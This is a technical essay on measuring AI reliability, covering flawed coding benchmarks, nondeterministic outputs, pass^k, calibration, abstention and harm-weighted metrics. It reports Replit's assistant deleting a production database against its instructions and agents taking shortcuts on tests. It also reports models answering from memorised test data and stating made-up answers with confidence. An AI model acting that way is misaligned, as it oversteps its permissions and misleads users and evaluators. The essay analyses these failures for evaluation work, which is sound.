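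Removing the flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise comes from how the auditors searched. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, and the models were instructed to skip any run that had passed. This procedure finds successes that the benchmark scored as failures but not failures that it scored as successes, so removing the tasks it flags can hardly lower a score. The 20.8% was too low because of scoring errors, and the 40.0% may be too high because failures scored as successes may remain in it.

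SWE-bench Verified contained many flawed tasks even though it had been checked thoroughly. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Epoch AI, a research group, was later confident that only 5% to 10% of those were flawed. OpenAI then audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. In February 2026 it reported that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description did not state, and in 18.8% they checked for functions it did not request. The audited tasks were the most likely to be flawed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower, but the audit still found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500.

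OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of the flawed tests and because models had seen some of the problems in training. A pass on an unfair test can be a sign that the model remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of these its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, along with the software version that had introduced it.

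OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

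Many of these errors start with the task description. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that experts revised 17 questions in BIXBench, a biology benchmark, to fix 24 problems, 21 of which were in the instructions. Engineers found five wrong verdicts for *Benchmark Factory*, all of them failures on tasks whose descriptions left out necessary details. A better judge wouldn't help much with these errors, because nobody had told the agent what counted as success.

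Vendrow and co-authors (2025) cleaned older benchmarks to find out whether models had solved simple tasks. Label errors matter more for this purpose than for ranking weak models. If 2% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect system scores about 98%, and the benchmark can't show whether any system fails on one task in 1,000.

### When a correct result may still be a failure

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that was told to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's code, but read the results from text files instead. Pan and colleagues would call this kind of success a reasoning failure, because they count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as one. The argument for counting such a success as a failure is that a test should predict future behaviour, and a shortcut may stop working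 after a small change in the task.

Critics reply that a right answer reached through bad reasoning is not a failure, because the user still got the right answer. The 2004 dependability taxonomy supports this view, since a bad reasoning step that never affects the service would be an error under its definitions, not a failure. In practice, judging the reasoning also adds another unreliable oracle, because a model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

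Whether to count a correct answer reached by luck or a shortcut as a success should depend on where the test tasks come from. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly and guesses on the other 10%, getting half of those right. If the questions are drawn from real use, it fails 5% of the time, and its users can expect the same rate. Counting the lucky guesses as failures would double the estimate and overstate how often users get wrong answers. But if an agent does well on a benchmark by finding the published answers online, the tester should exclude those successes, because its users won't benefit from them. Where the reasoning is part of the product, as in a maths tutor's worked solution, an invalid step is a failure even if the final answer is correct.

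Other outputs satisfy some people and not others. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, often because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. A hobbyist might still use the same patches. Zhao, who defines failure separately for each group of users, points out that the people who rate outputs may want different things from the people who use them. A majority vote can completely hide disagreement among raters. If three of five raters accept each of 1,000 emails and the other two reject it, no email counts as a failure by majority vote, even though 40% of the individual ratings are rejections.

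Judging outputs by each user's own requirements can make systems hard to compare and let anybody call any output a failure after the fact. A user may also like a wrong answer. These problems are much smaller if each group of users writes down its requirements before the test and every group must require factual accuracy. Each system then has several failure rates instead of one, which is less convenient but more useful to a buyer who knows which group they belong to.

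An agent can also cause harm while completing its task, for instance by deleting a customer database while fixing a bug. Pan and colleagues want definitions of failure to cover unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools, regardless of the final result. This fits the engineering definition of reliability, because an agent that deletes the database has not performed as required.

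Deciding which side effects count as failures is difficult because almost every action has some. If failures are rare, a judge that flags leftover temporary files will raise more false alarms than it finds real failures. A single count also gives a deleted database the same weight as a misspelt name, so some researchers prefer to report harm separately. Either way, testers need a list of forbidden effects before they start. For the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who wanted to get round the rules. They used a language model to look for violations, so their counts also include the model's errors.

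## Consistency across repeated runs and reworded requests

A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another, and even a perfect oracle judges only one output at a time. A single pass therefore doesn't show whether the system always handles the task or passed by chance. To find out, testers need to run the task repeatedly, preferably with several wordings of the request.

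### Why identical requests get different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same request should always produce the same text.

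Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the runs began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

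Repeated runs of a language model can differ because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model does an enormous number of such sums for every token, and when two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can determine which one the model outputs.

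Researchers disagree about why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the parallel threads on a graphics chip, whose order of execution can vary. Thinking Machines quotes this explanation but rejects it, because a chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets the same bits every time. It attributes the change to batching instead. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The reply to one customer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

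In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model over 32,640 steps, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed the likeliest token at 62 steps (0.19%), and in every case the top two tokens had been nearly tied. One changed token can change the rest of an answer. If every step independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have a 61% chance of changing somewhere.

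Many of these changes are harmless. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are right. But Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy can change too. They tested four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was only about 1 point, presumably because gains and losses mostly cancel over more problems. A researcher who compares two methods with one run each on AIME'24 could easily mistake the effect of different hardware or batch size for an improvement in the method.

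Engineers can remove this variation, but the system then needs more time, memory or computing. When Thinking Machines replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a server with such routines took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 also works well. Yuan and colleagues found almost no variation in accuracy with 32 bits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens, but estimated that 32 bits requires roughly twice the memory and computing.

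Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried training models to separate the two leading tokens more clearly. The share of maths answers that changed when run in a batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but the models' accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

Testers can also miss the problem because of the text length they happen to choose. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching didn't affect one model's scores on 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, but on 384-token texts, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the scores at more than half of the steps. Most customers of a commercial service can't control its hardware or batches, so they have to run each task several times and count how often the results differ.

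### pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

Suppose a system succeeds on a given task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. (Here p is the chance of success, not of failure.) There are two common ways to summarise k runs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, pass@8 is almost 100% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can check eight attempts automatically and keep one that works. An airline whose chatbot answers the same refund question for eight customers needs pass^8, because nobody checks the answers before the customers act on them.

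Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency, which is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the probability that a run of the task succeeds. Two runs of a task have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)². Outcome consistency rescales this probability so that a task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task with p = 0.9 scores 0.64.

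*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation group METR, reports results for GPT-5, now an old model, on tasks near its time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it is about as likely to succeed as to fail. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table assumes that it succeeded half of the time on the mixed third, and compares it with two imaginary agents that have the same average success rate.

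| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task has even odds | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0 |
| A third always succeed, a third always fail, a third have even odds | 50% | 67% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Half always succeed, half always fail | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

An average of 50% is therefore compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 0.4% to 50%. After a failure, the agent in the top row of the table will almost certainly succeed within a few more attempts, whereas retrying with the agent in the bottom row is a waste of money.

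These differences matter only to someone who repeats the same task. A firm that has an agent prepare the same kind of report from the same files every morning needs to know pass^k, but a freelancer who gives it a new job each time can mostly rely on the average success rate.

METR runs each task six times, and a task with a 90% chance of success passes all six runs 53% of the time. Some of the tasks that "always" succeeded would therefore probably fail on a later run. If every task in the third that always succeeded had a true success rate of 95%, pass^8 for the whole set would be 22% instead of 33%.

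Small numbers of runs also bias the estimates. If a tester calculates outcome consistency from the observed success rate over K runs, the result is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. A task with even odds then scores an average of 0.2 over five runs instead of 0, and any task scores 1 if the tester runs it only once. Estimates of pass^4 have the same problem. If a task passes five runs out of six, its observed success rate is 83%, and raising that to the fourth power gives 48%. It's better to calculate the share of all possible sets of four runs that contain only passes, because this estimate is right on average over many tasks, while the simpler one is too high. Six runs contain 15 such sets, of which 5 have only passes, so the better estimate is 33%.

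### Consistent failure and wanted variety

A system that fails every task on every run has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. Rabanser and colleagues intended their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this makes the number easy to misread. If engineers improve an agent from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, while its pass^k rises from 0 to 0.5^k. Pass^k is the better summary for a buyer, but outcome consistency is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether failures will be easy to reproduce.

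Outcome consistency also leaves out everything except success and failure. An agent that ruins a different file on each run scores 1, just like one that makes the same mistake every time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it spends. A bank's auditors, for instance, may need every loan application to go through the same checks in the same order, even if a different order would lead to the same decision.

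Users may not want this consistency in creative work. Someone who asks for a café name ten times hopes for ten different names. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a consistent sequence of actions may be less desirable in open-ended creative work, and suggest leaving this kind of consistency out of the score. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) takes a much stronger position, and its subtitle begins "Why Deterministic Inference Kills".

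The conflict mostly goes away once testers judge an output's success separately from its wording. The café owner wants varied names, but each must be spelled correctly and not already be used by the rival across the street. An oracle that checks those requirements can find perfect outcome consistency in ten completely different answers. If variety is itself a requirement, the tester can treat the set of ten as one demand and count it as a failure if it contains duplicates.

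Making a system deterministic doesn't make it correct. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, and engineers fix each answer to one of its outputs at random. About half of the tasks will then always succeed and the other half will always fail. This moves the agent from the top row of the table to the bottom row, but its average stays at 50%. Determinism also fixes the answer only for one exact wording, and customers rarely word a question the same way.

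### Reworded requests

Operational profiles usually group requests by task, which hides differences between wordings. Zhao wants assessors to model this variation explicitly, under the name "local probabilistic robustness". For one demand, let q(x) be the share of users who phrase it as x, and s(x) the chance that the system succeeds on that phrasing. Then

local robustness = Σ q(x) s(x)

For example, suppose that customers ask an airline's chatbot for a refund in three ways.

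| Wording | Share of customers | Success rate | Contribution to failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "How do I get a refund?" | 70% | 99% | 0.7% |
| "I want my money back" | 25% | 95% | 1.25% |
| "flight cancelled??? refund" | 5% | 40% | 3% |

Local robustness is 95%. A tester who tries only the most common wording will report 99% and miss most of the failures, since the rarest wording causes about 60% of them. Averaging the three wordings equally gives 78%, which is too low.

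To use the formula, testers must decide which requests mean the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as two wordings of one task. "Pause my plan" looks similar but calls for a different action. If testers use a language model to reword requests, some of its versions may change the task, and a system that handles the changed task correctly will be marked wrong.

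Rabanser and colleagues measure prompt robustness more simply, as accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. This needs no data about users, but gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks as first worded. After rewording, it fails 20 of those and completes the 20 it had failed before. Its prompt robustness is 1, although rewording changed the outcome of 40 tasks. Comparing outcomes task by task, with several runs of each wording to allow for ordinary randomness, would reveal these changes.

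Early chat models could be very sensitive to wording and layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and co-authors changed only the format of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation, and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. This was a good reason to stop trusting scores from a single prompt. But the figure is a maximum for a model that is long out of date, so it is little guide to the failure rate of any current system.

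### Humanity's First Exam

The more recent *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark Google published in November, tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues collected elementary language model mistakes that people had shared on social media. They used these to draw up a list of basic skills, then wrote new questions that each test one skill. To qualify, a question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models from earlier in the year also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

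*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

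The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on the stricter family score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once, so Kelly and colleagues describe the difference as a gap between what models can do and what they do reliably. The gap was 7.6 points for the best model and 80.1 points for the worst.

Some of this drop occurs because a model has 16 chances to make a mistake instead of one. Faisal reports that the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes were spread randomly over all the questions, it would get all 16 answers right in 70% of families. It actually did so in 92.4%, which means that its mistakes are concentrated in a small number of families, much as GPT-5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If every mistake had fallen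 in a family where it got all 16 answers wrong, its score would have been 97.8%.

The family score also doesn't distinguish sensitivity to wording from random variation. A model loses credit in the same way whether it always gets one variation wrong or makes a single mistake in 16 answers. Kelly and colleagues define pass^k for single questions, which helps distinguish the two. The variations can change the objects in a picture as well as the words, so a model that always gets one variation wrong might have no trouble with rewording.

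Every original question was one that some model had already answered incorrectly, so the scores don't show how often users will get wrong answers to everyday questions. Human raters also missed some of the questions, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, which is lower than the best models' single-attempt scores.

Problems with vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, so the models' error rate on questions with images was at least about twice their rate on text-only questions. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual questions than with text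 and symbols. A warehouse that wants a model to count boxes in photographs should therefore give the image results more weight than the overall score, while a law firm that sends only text should give them less.

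## Confidence scores and abstention

A warehouse that uses a model to count boxes in photographs will get some wrong counts. These errors do less damage if the model marks the photographs whose counts are doubtful, because staff can then recount those boxes by hand.

Suppose a warehouse tests two models that count the items in photographs. Out of 1,000 photographs, the first model miscounts 50 and marks none as doubtful. The second miscounts 100 but marks 120 as doubtful, including 90 of those it miscounted. If staff recount those 120 correctly, only 10 wrong counts remain. To get the first model's wrong counts down to 10, staff would have to recount about 800 photographs chosen at random. The warehouse can therefore rely more on the second model, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

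A system can warn users that its answer may be wrong by attaching a confidence score. It can also abstain, which means declining to answer or handing the task to a person.

### Four measures of confidence

Calibration error measures how far a system's stated confidence is from its success rate. Testers group tasks by confidence, find the gap between success rate and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps:

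calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, and N is the total. If a model reports 90% confidence on half of its tasks but gets only 80% of those right, and its confidence matches its accuracy on the other half, its calibration error is 0.05.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 if every success has a higher score than every failure, and 0.5 if confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling them apart. Statisticians call this AUROC.

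The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

An error-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes when users accept only the more confident answers. The tester ranks the answers by confidence, keeps the top share, and plots the error rate among those answers against the share kept.

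The table compares three imaginary systems that each get 80 out of 100 tasks right. System A always reports 80% confidence. System B reports 98% on 50 tasks and gets 49 of them right, and it reports 62% on the other 50 and gets 31 right. System C reports 100% on every success and 99% on every failure.

| System | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Error rate on the most confident half |
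| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 20% |
| B | 0 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 2% |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0% |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its confidence scores to decide which answers to check. (Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula gives no credit for ties, so under it A's discrimination would be 0.) System B is just as well calibrated and far more useful. A user who can accept errors in 5% of answers could use it for about 54% of the tasks and do the rest by hand.

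System C is very overconfident when it is wrong, but a user who checks every answer with a confidence below 100% will catch every mistake. A buyer who compared only Brier scores would choose System A, because its score is better, even though C is more useful for deciding which answers to check. An engineer could also easily repair C by relabelling 99% as 0%, while no relabelling would help A.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that calibration error is a poor measure of how often a model makes things up. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer has zero calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the maximum possible calibration error if they are all right.

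### Getting a confidence score from a language model

The easiest confidence score to obtain is the probability of the whole answer, which testers can calculate from the model's token probabilities. Kalai and colleagues show why the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word, tends to produce calibrated probabilities, and they cite experiments from 2022 and 2023 that found this in practice. But Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues write in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) that later training on human feedback can ruin the calibration, and that users sometimes can't get a model's confidence at all. Token probabilities also measure confidence in a particular wording, so if a model splits its probability between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", each answer looks doubtful even though both are right.

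Confidence can also be judged from what the model writes about its own answer, but unprompted hedges such as "probably" are weak evidence. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and discrimination was only 0.56. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one, so a hedge is a good reason to check an answer, but its absence is little reassurance. Even when a question left out what it was referring to, only 5.7% of the attempted answers first stated an assumption or pointed out the gap.

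Testers can also ask a model to rate its confidence as a number, as Rabanser and colleagues did with agents after each task. This gives a score for every answer, but the score may not match any doubt the model had while working. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its Claude Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

A third method is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the model gave its first answer; otherwise, it abstained. Each model's results give two points on an error-coverage curve. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

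| Model | Questions answered, no check | Answers wrong, no check | Questions answered, with check | Answers wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check roughly halved the error rate for Gemini and GPT-5. It did much less for Claude, which had declined a third of the questions without it. Checking for agreement can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, like the airline chatbot's wrong refund limit. All four models are now old, but this limitation applies to newer ones too.

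Confidence scores that work on one mix of tasks may be useless on another. Suppose the assistant that gets 99% of translations and 80% of spreadsheet formulas right reports exactly those two figures as its confidence. On an equal mix of the two tasks, its calibration error is zero and its discrimination is 0.75, because the scores distinguish translations from formulas. For a user who sends only formulas, the calibration error is still zero, but discrimination falls to 0.5 because correct and incorrect formulas get the same score.

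Calibration can also fail to carry over from one mix of tasks to another. If the assistant reported 98% on everything, it would be well calibrated for the translator whose requests are 95% translations, but 17 points overconfident for the accountant whose requests are 95% formulas. Evidence from real agents is limited, though Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had generally improved in recent models on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks. A tester should therefore measure confidence separately for each kind of task in the operational profile.

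### Whether an abstention is a failure

A hospital's program that passes an unclear scan to a radiologist has done its job if the radiologist reads it within the hour. If no radiologist is on duty, the same decision leaves the patient without a diagnosis. Zhao therefore wants every assessment to state how handing over or abandoning a task affects the outcome.

Some tests count a correct abstention as a success, so the tester must know which questions the system should decline. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions, all of which the system should decline for lack of evidence, so a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would score 100%. The paper also includes a mixed test that can detect unnecessary abstention. On that test, the proposed method led two models to decline 10% of the questions they could have answered.

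Treating abstention as a third outcome avoids this problem. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, tied on accuracy, each describing 38.8% of the test subjects correctly. But Llama made things up in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined more often. A model can also be too cautious, and GPT-5-Mini declined about half the questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats answering fewer questions as a failure only when the error rate is reported alongside it.

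Zhou and colleagues compared how often 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 answered correctly, answered wrongly or avoided the question, on tasks that ranged from addition to graduate-level science. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often than the raw models before them, but they were also wrong more often, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question, and plausible wrong answers replaced much of the earlier avoidance.

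Part of that decline is less worrying than it sounds, because much of the raw models' avoidance was uninterpretable text rather than an admission of ignorance. More seriously, errors increased with difficulty but avoidance seldom did. No level of difficulty was safe for users, because the models neither always answered easy questions correctly nor always declined hard ones.

Later models vary widely. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions. Its prompt includes the instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, as an example in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the first results, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The test also has a "hallucination rate", the share of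 wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 3 Flash reached 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, so when it lacked the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining. The 91% is not its error rate across all questions, because the measure excludes those it got right.

In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, two Gemini 4 models have a hallucination rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Those two figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, which means it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't get right.

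Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right and more wrong answers. The difference in net scores is within the margin of error, so the net score alone would not show this change in behaviour.

A hallucination rate is also hard to interpret without details of the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI first published a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, changed it to 2% within hours, and later changed it back. Two Stanford researchers told her that the model's technical documentation gave barely any details of the evaluation and omitted even the number of questions.

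### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Most benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 marks on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that made-up answers persist because developers optimize models for test scores, and guessing raises those scores. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

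The SimpleQA results show how much the scoring rule matters. The last three columns give the scores when an abstention counts as a failure, as neutral (with one mark deducted for each wrong answer), and as a success.

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Abstention fails | Right minus wrong | Abstention succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | 23.2 |
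| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | 79.2 |
| A program that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

OpenAI's o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy but scores much worse under the other two rules. Any penalty above about 0.08 marks per wrong answer reverses the ranking. Those two rules are also flawed, because a program that never answers beats both models under them.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a wrong answer costs L marks and an abstention costs nothing, a guess with probability q of being right is worth q − (1 − q)L on average. Guessing therefore pays only when

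q > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Instructing GPT-5-mini to make its best guess raised its accuracy from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It answered many questions on which it had previously abstained, but only about 9% of those answers were right, compared with 43% for the questions it had originally chosen to answer. The two-answer consistency check lowered the ordinary accuracy of all four larger models. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without it, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

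The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that benchmarks cause models to guess, because the experiments changed the models' instructions but not their training. Another possible cause, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that training on human feedback has usually penalised answers that sound uncertain. That pressure would remain even if every leaderboard changed its scoring. GPT-5-mini learned to decline most SimpleQA questions while the leading benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so the benchmarks' incentive is not decisive.

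The link is most direct when a benchmark's questions are also used for training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When developers use it for reinforcement learning, any response without the number in the answer key earns zero reward, including an honest admission of doubt.

Models would still need to abstain even with better scoring. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a calibrated model that has only been pretrained has an error rate at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model can be expected to make up at least about 20% of birthdays. Web search can supply some missing facts, but not birthdays that were never published.

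Another objection is that real users rarely state a penalty. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and they also concede that their three outcomes do not cover a useful reply such as "I would guess 1974, but check". A single penalty also does not suit every case, since an invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

An organisation can work out a confidence threshold from its own costs. If a wrong count costs a warehouse $50 to sort out and a manual recount costs $5, the warehouse should accept the model's count only when the chance of a mistake is below 10%. To apply that rule, it needs counts with a 90% confidence score to be right nine times out of ten on its own photographs.

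## Severity of failure and combined reliability scores

The warehouse could use a single confidence threshold because every wrong count cost it about $50. The harm from an agent's failures can vary far more, but a failure count weights them all equally. If an agent writes a date in the wrong format, somebody corrects it in a few seconds. But in 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, although its instructions forbade this.

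### Expected severity and what it hides

The simplest way to include harm is to multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by how much harm it does on average when it breaks one:

expected severity = probability of a violation × mean harm per violation

Rabanser and colleagues use this formula for agents and trace it to a 1981 definition of risk by Kaplan and Garrick. The table applies the formula to two imaginary agents.

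| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a violation per task | 10% | 0.001% |
| Harm per violation | $10 | $100,000 |
| Expected severity per task | $1 | $1 |
| Chance of no violation in 1,000 tasks | practically zero | 99% |

Over 1,000 tasks, Agent A's violations will almost certainly cost between $700 and $1,300, which a company can budget for. Agent B will probably cause no loss, but there is a 1% chance that it loses $100,000, which could close a small firm.

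Agent B also looks much better in testing. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks will most likely see no violations. Under the zero-failure bound, a tester needs about 300,000 tasks without a violation to show that an agent breaks a rule at most once in 100,000 tasks.

Aviation avoids this problem by sorting failures into classes, from minor to catastrophic, and setting a separate maximum probability for each. A company could do the same, for example by allowing a minor violation in one in five tasks but a catastrophic one in one in 10 million. Agent A meets both limits, while Agent B exceeds the second by a factor of 100.

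Harm also depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. If a programmer approves each command before it runs, an attempt to delete the database is only a nuisance. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want stricter requirements for agents that act without review.

### Twelve metrics from Princeton

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University identified four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and turned them into twelve metrics for AI agents. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

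| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs use similar amounts of time, money and computing |
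| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on reworded tasks, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
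| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the usual Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | One minus the mean severity among tasks with a violation |

Suppose an agent books a flight by searching, checking the fare rules and paying. On the next run it checks the rules first, then searches and pays. The mix of actions is identical, so the score for action mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps, so the score for action order is 0.33. The score for resource use is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. If v is 0.3, the score is 0.74.

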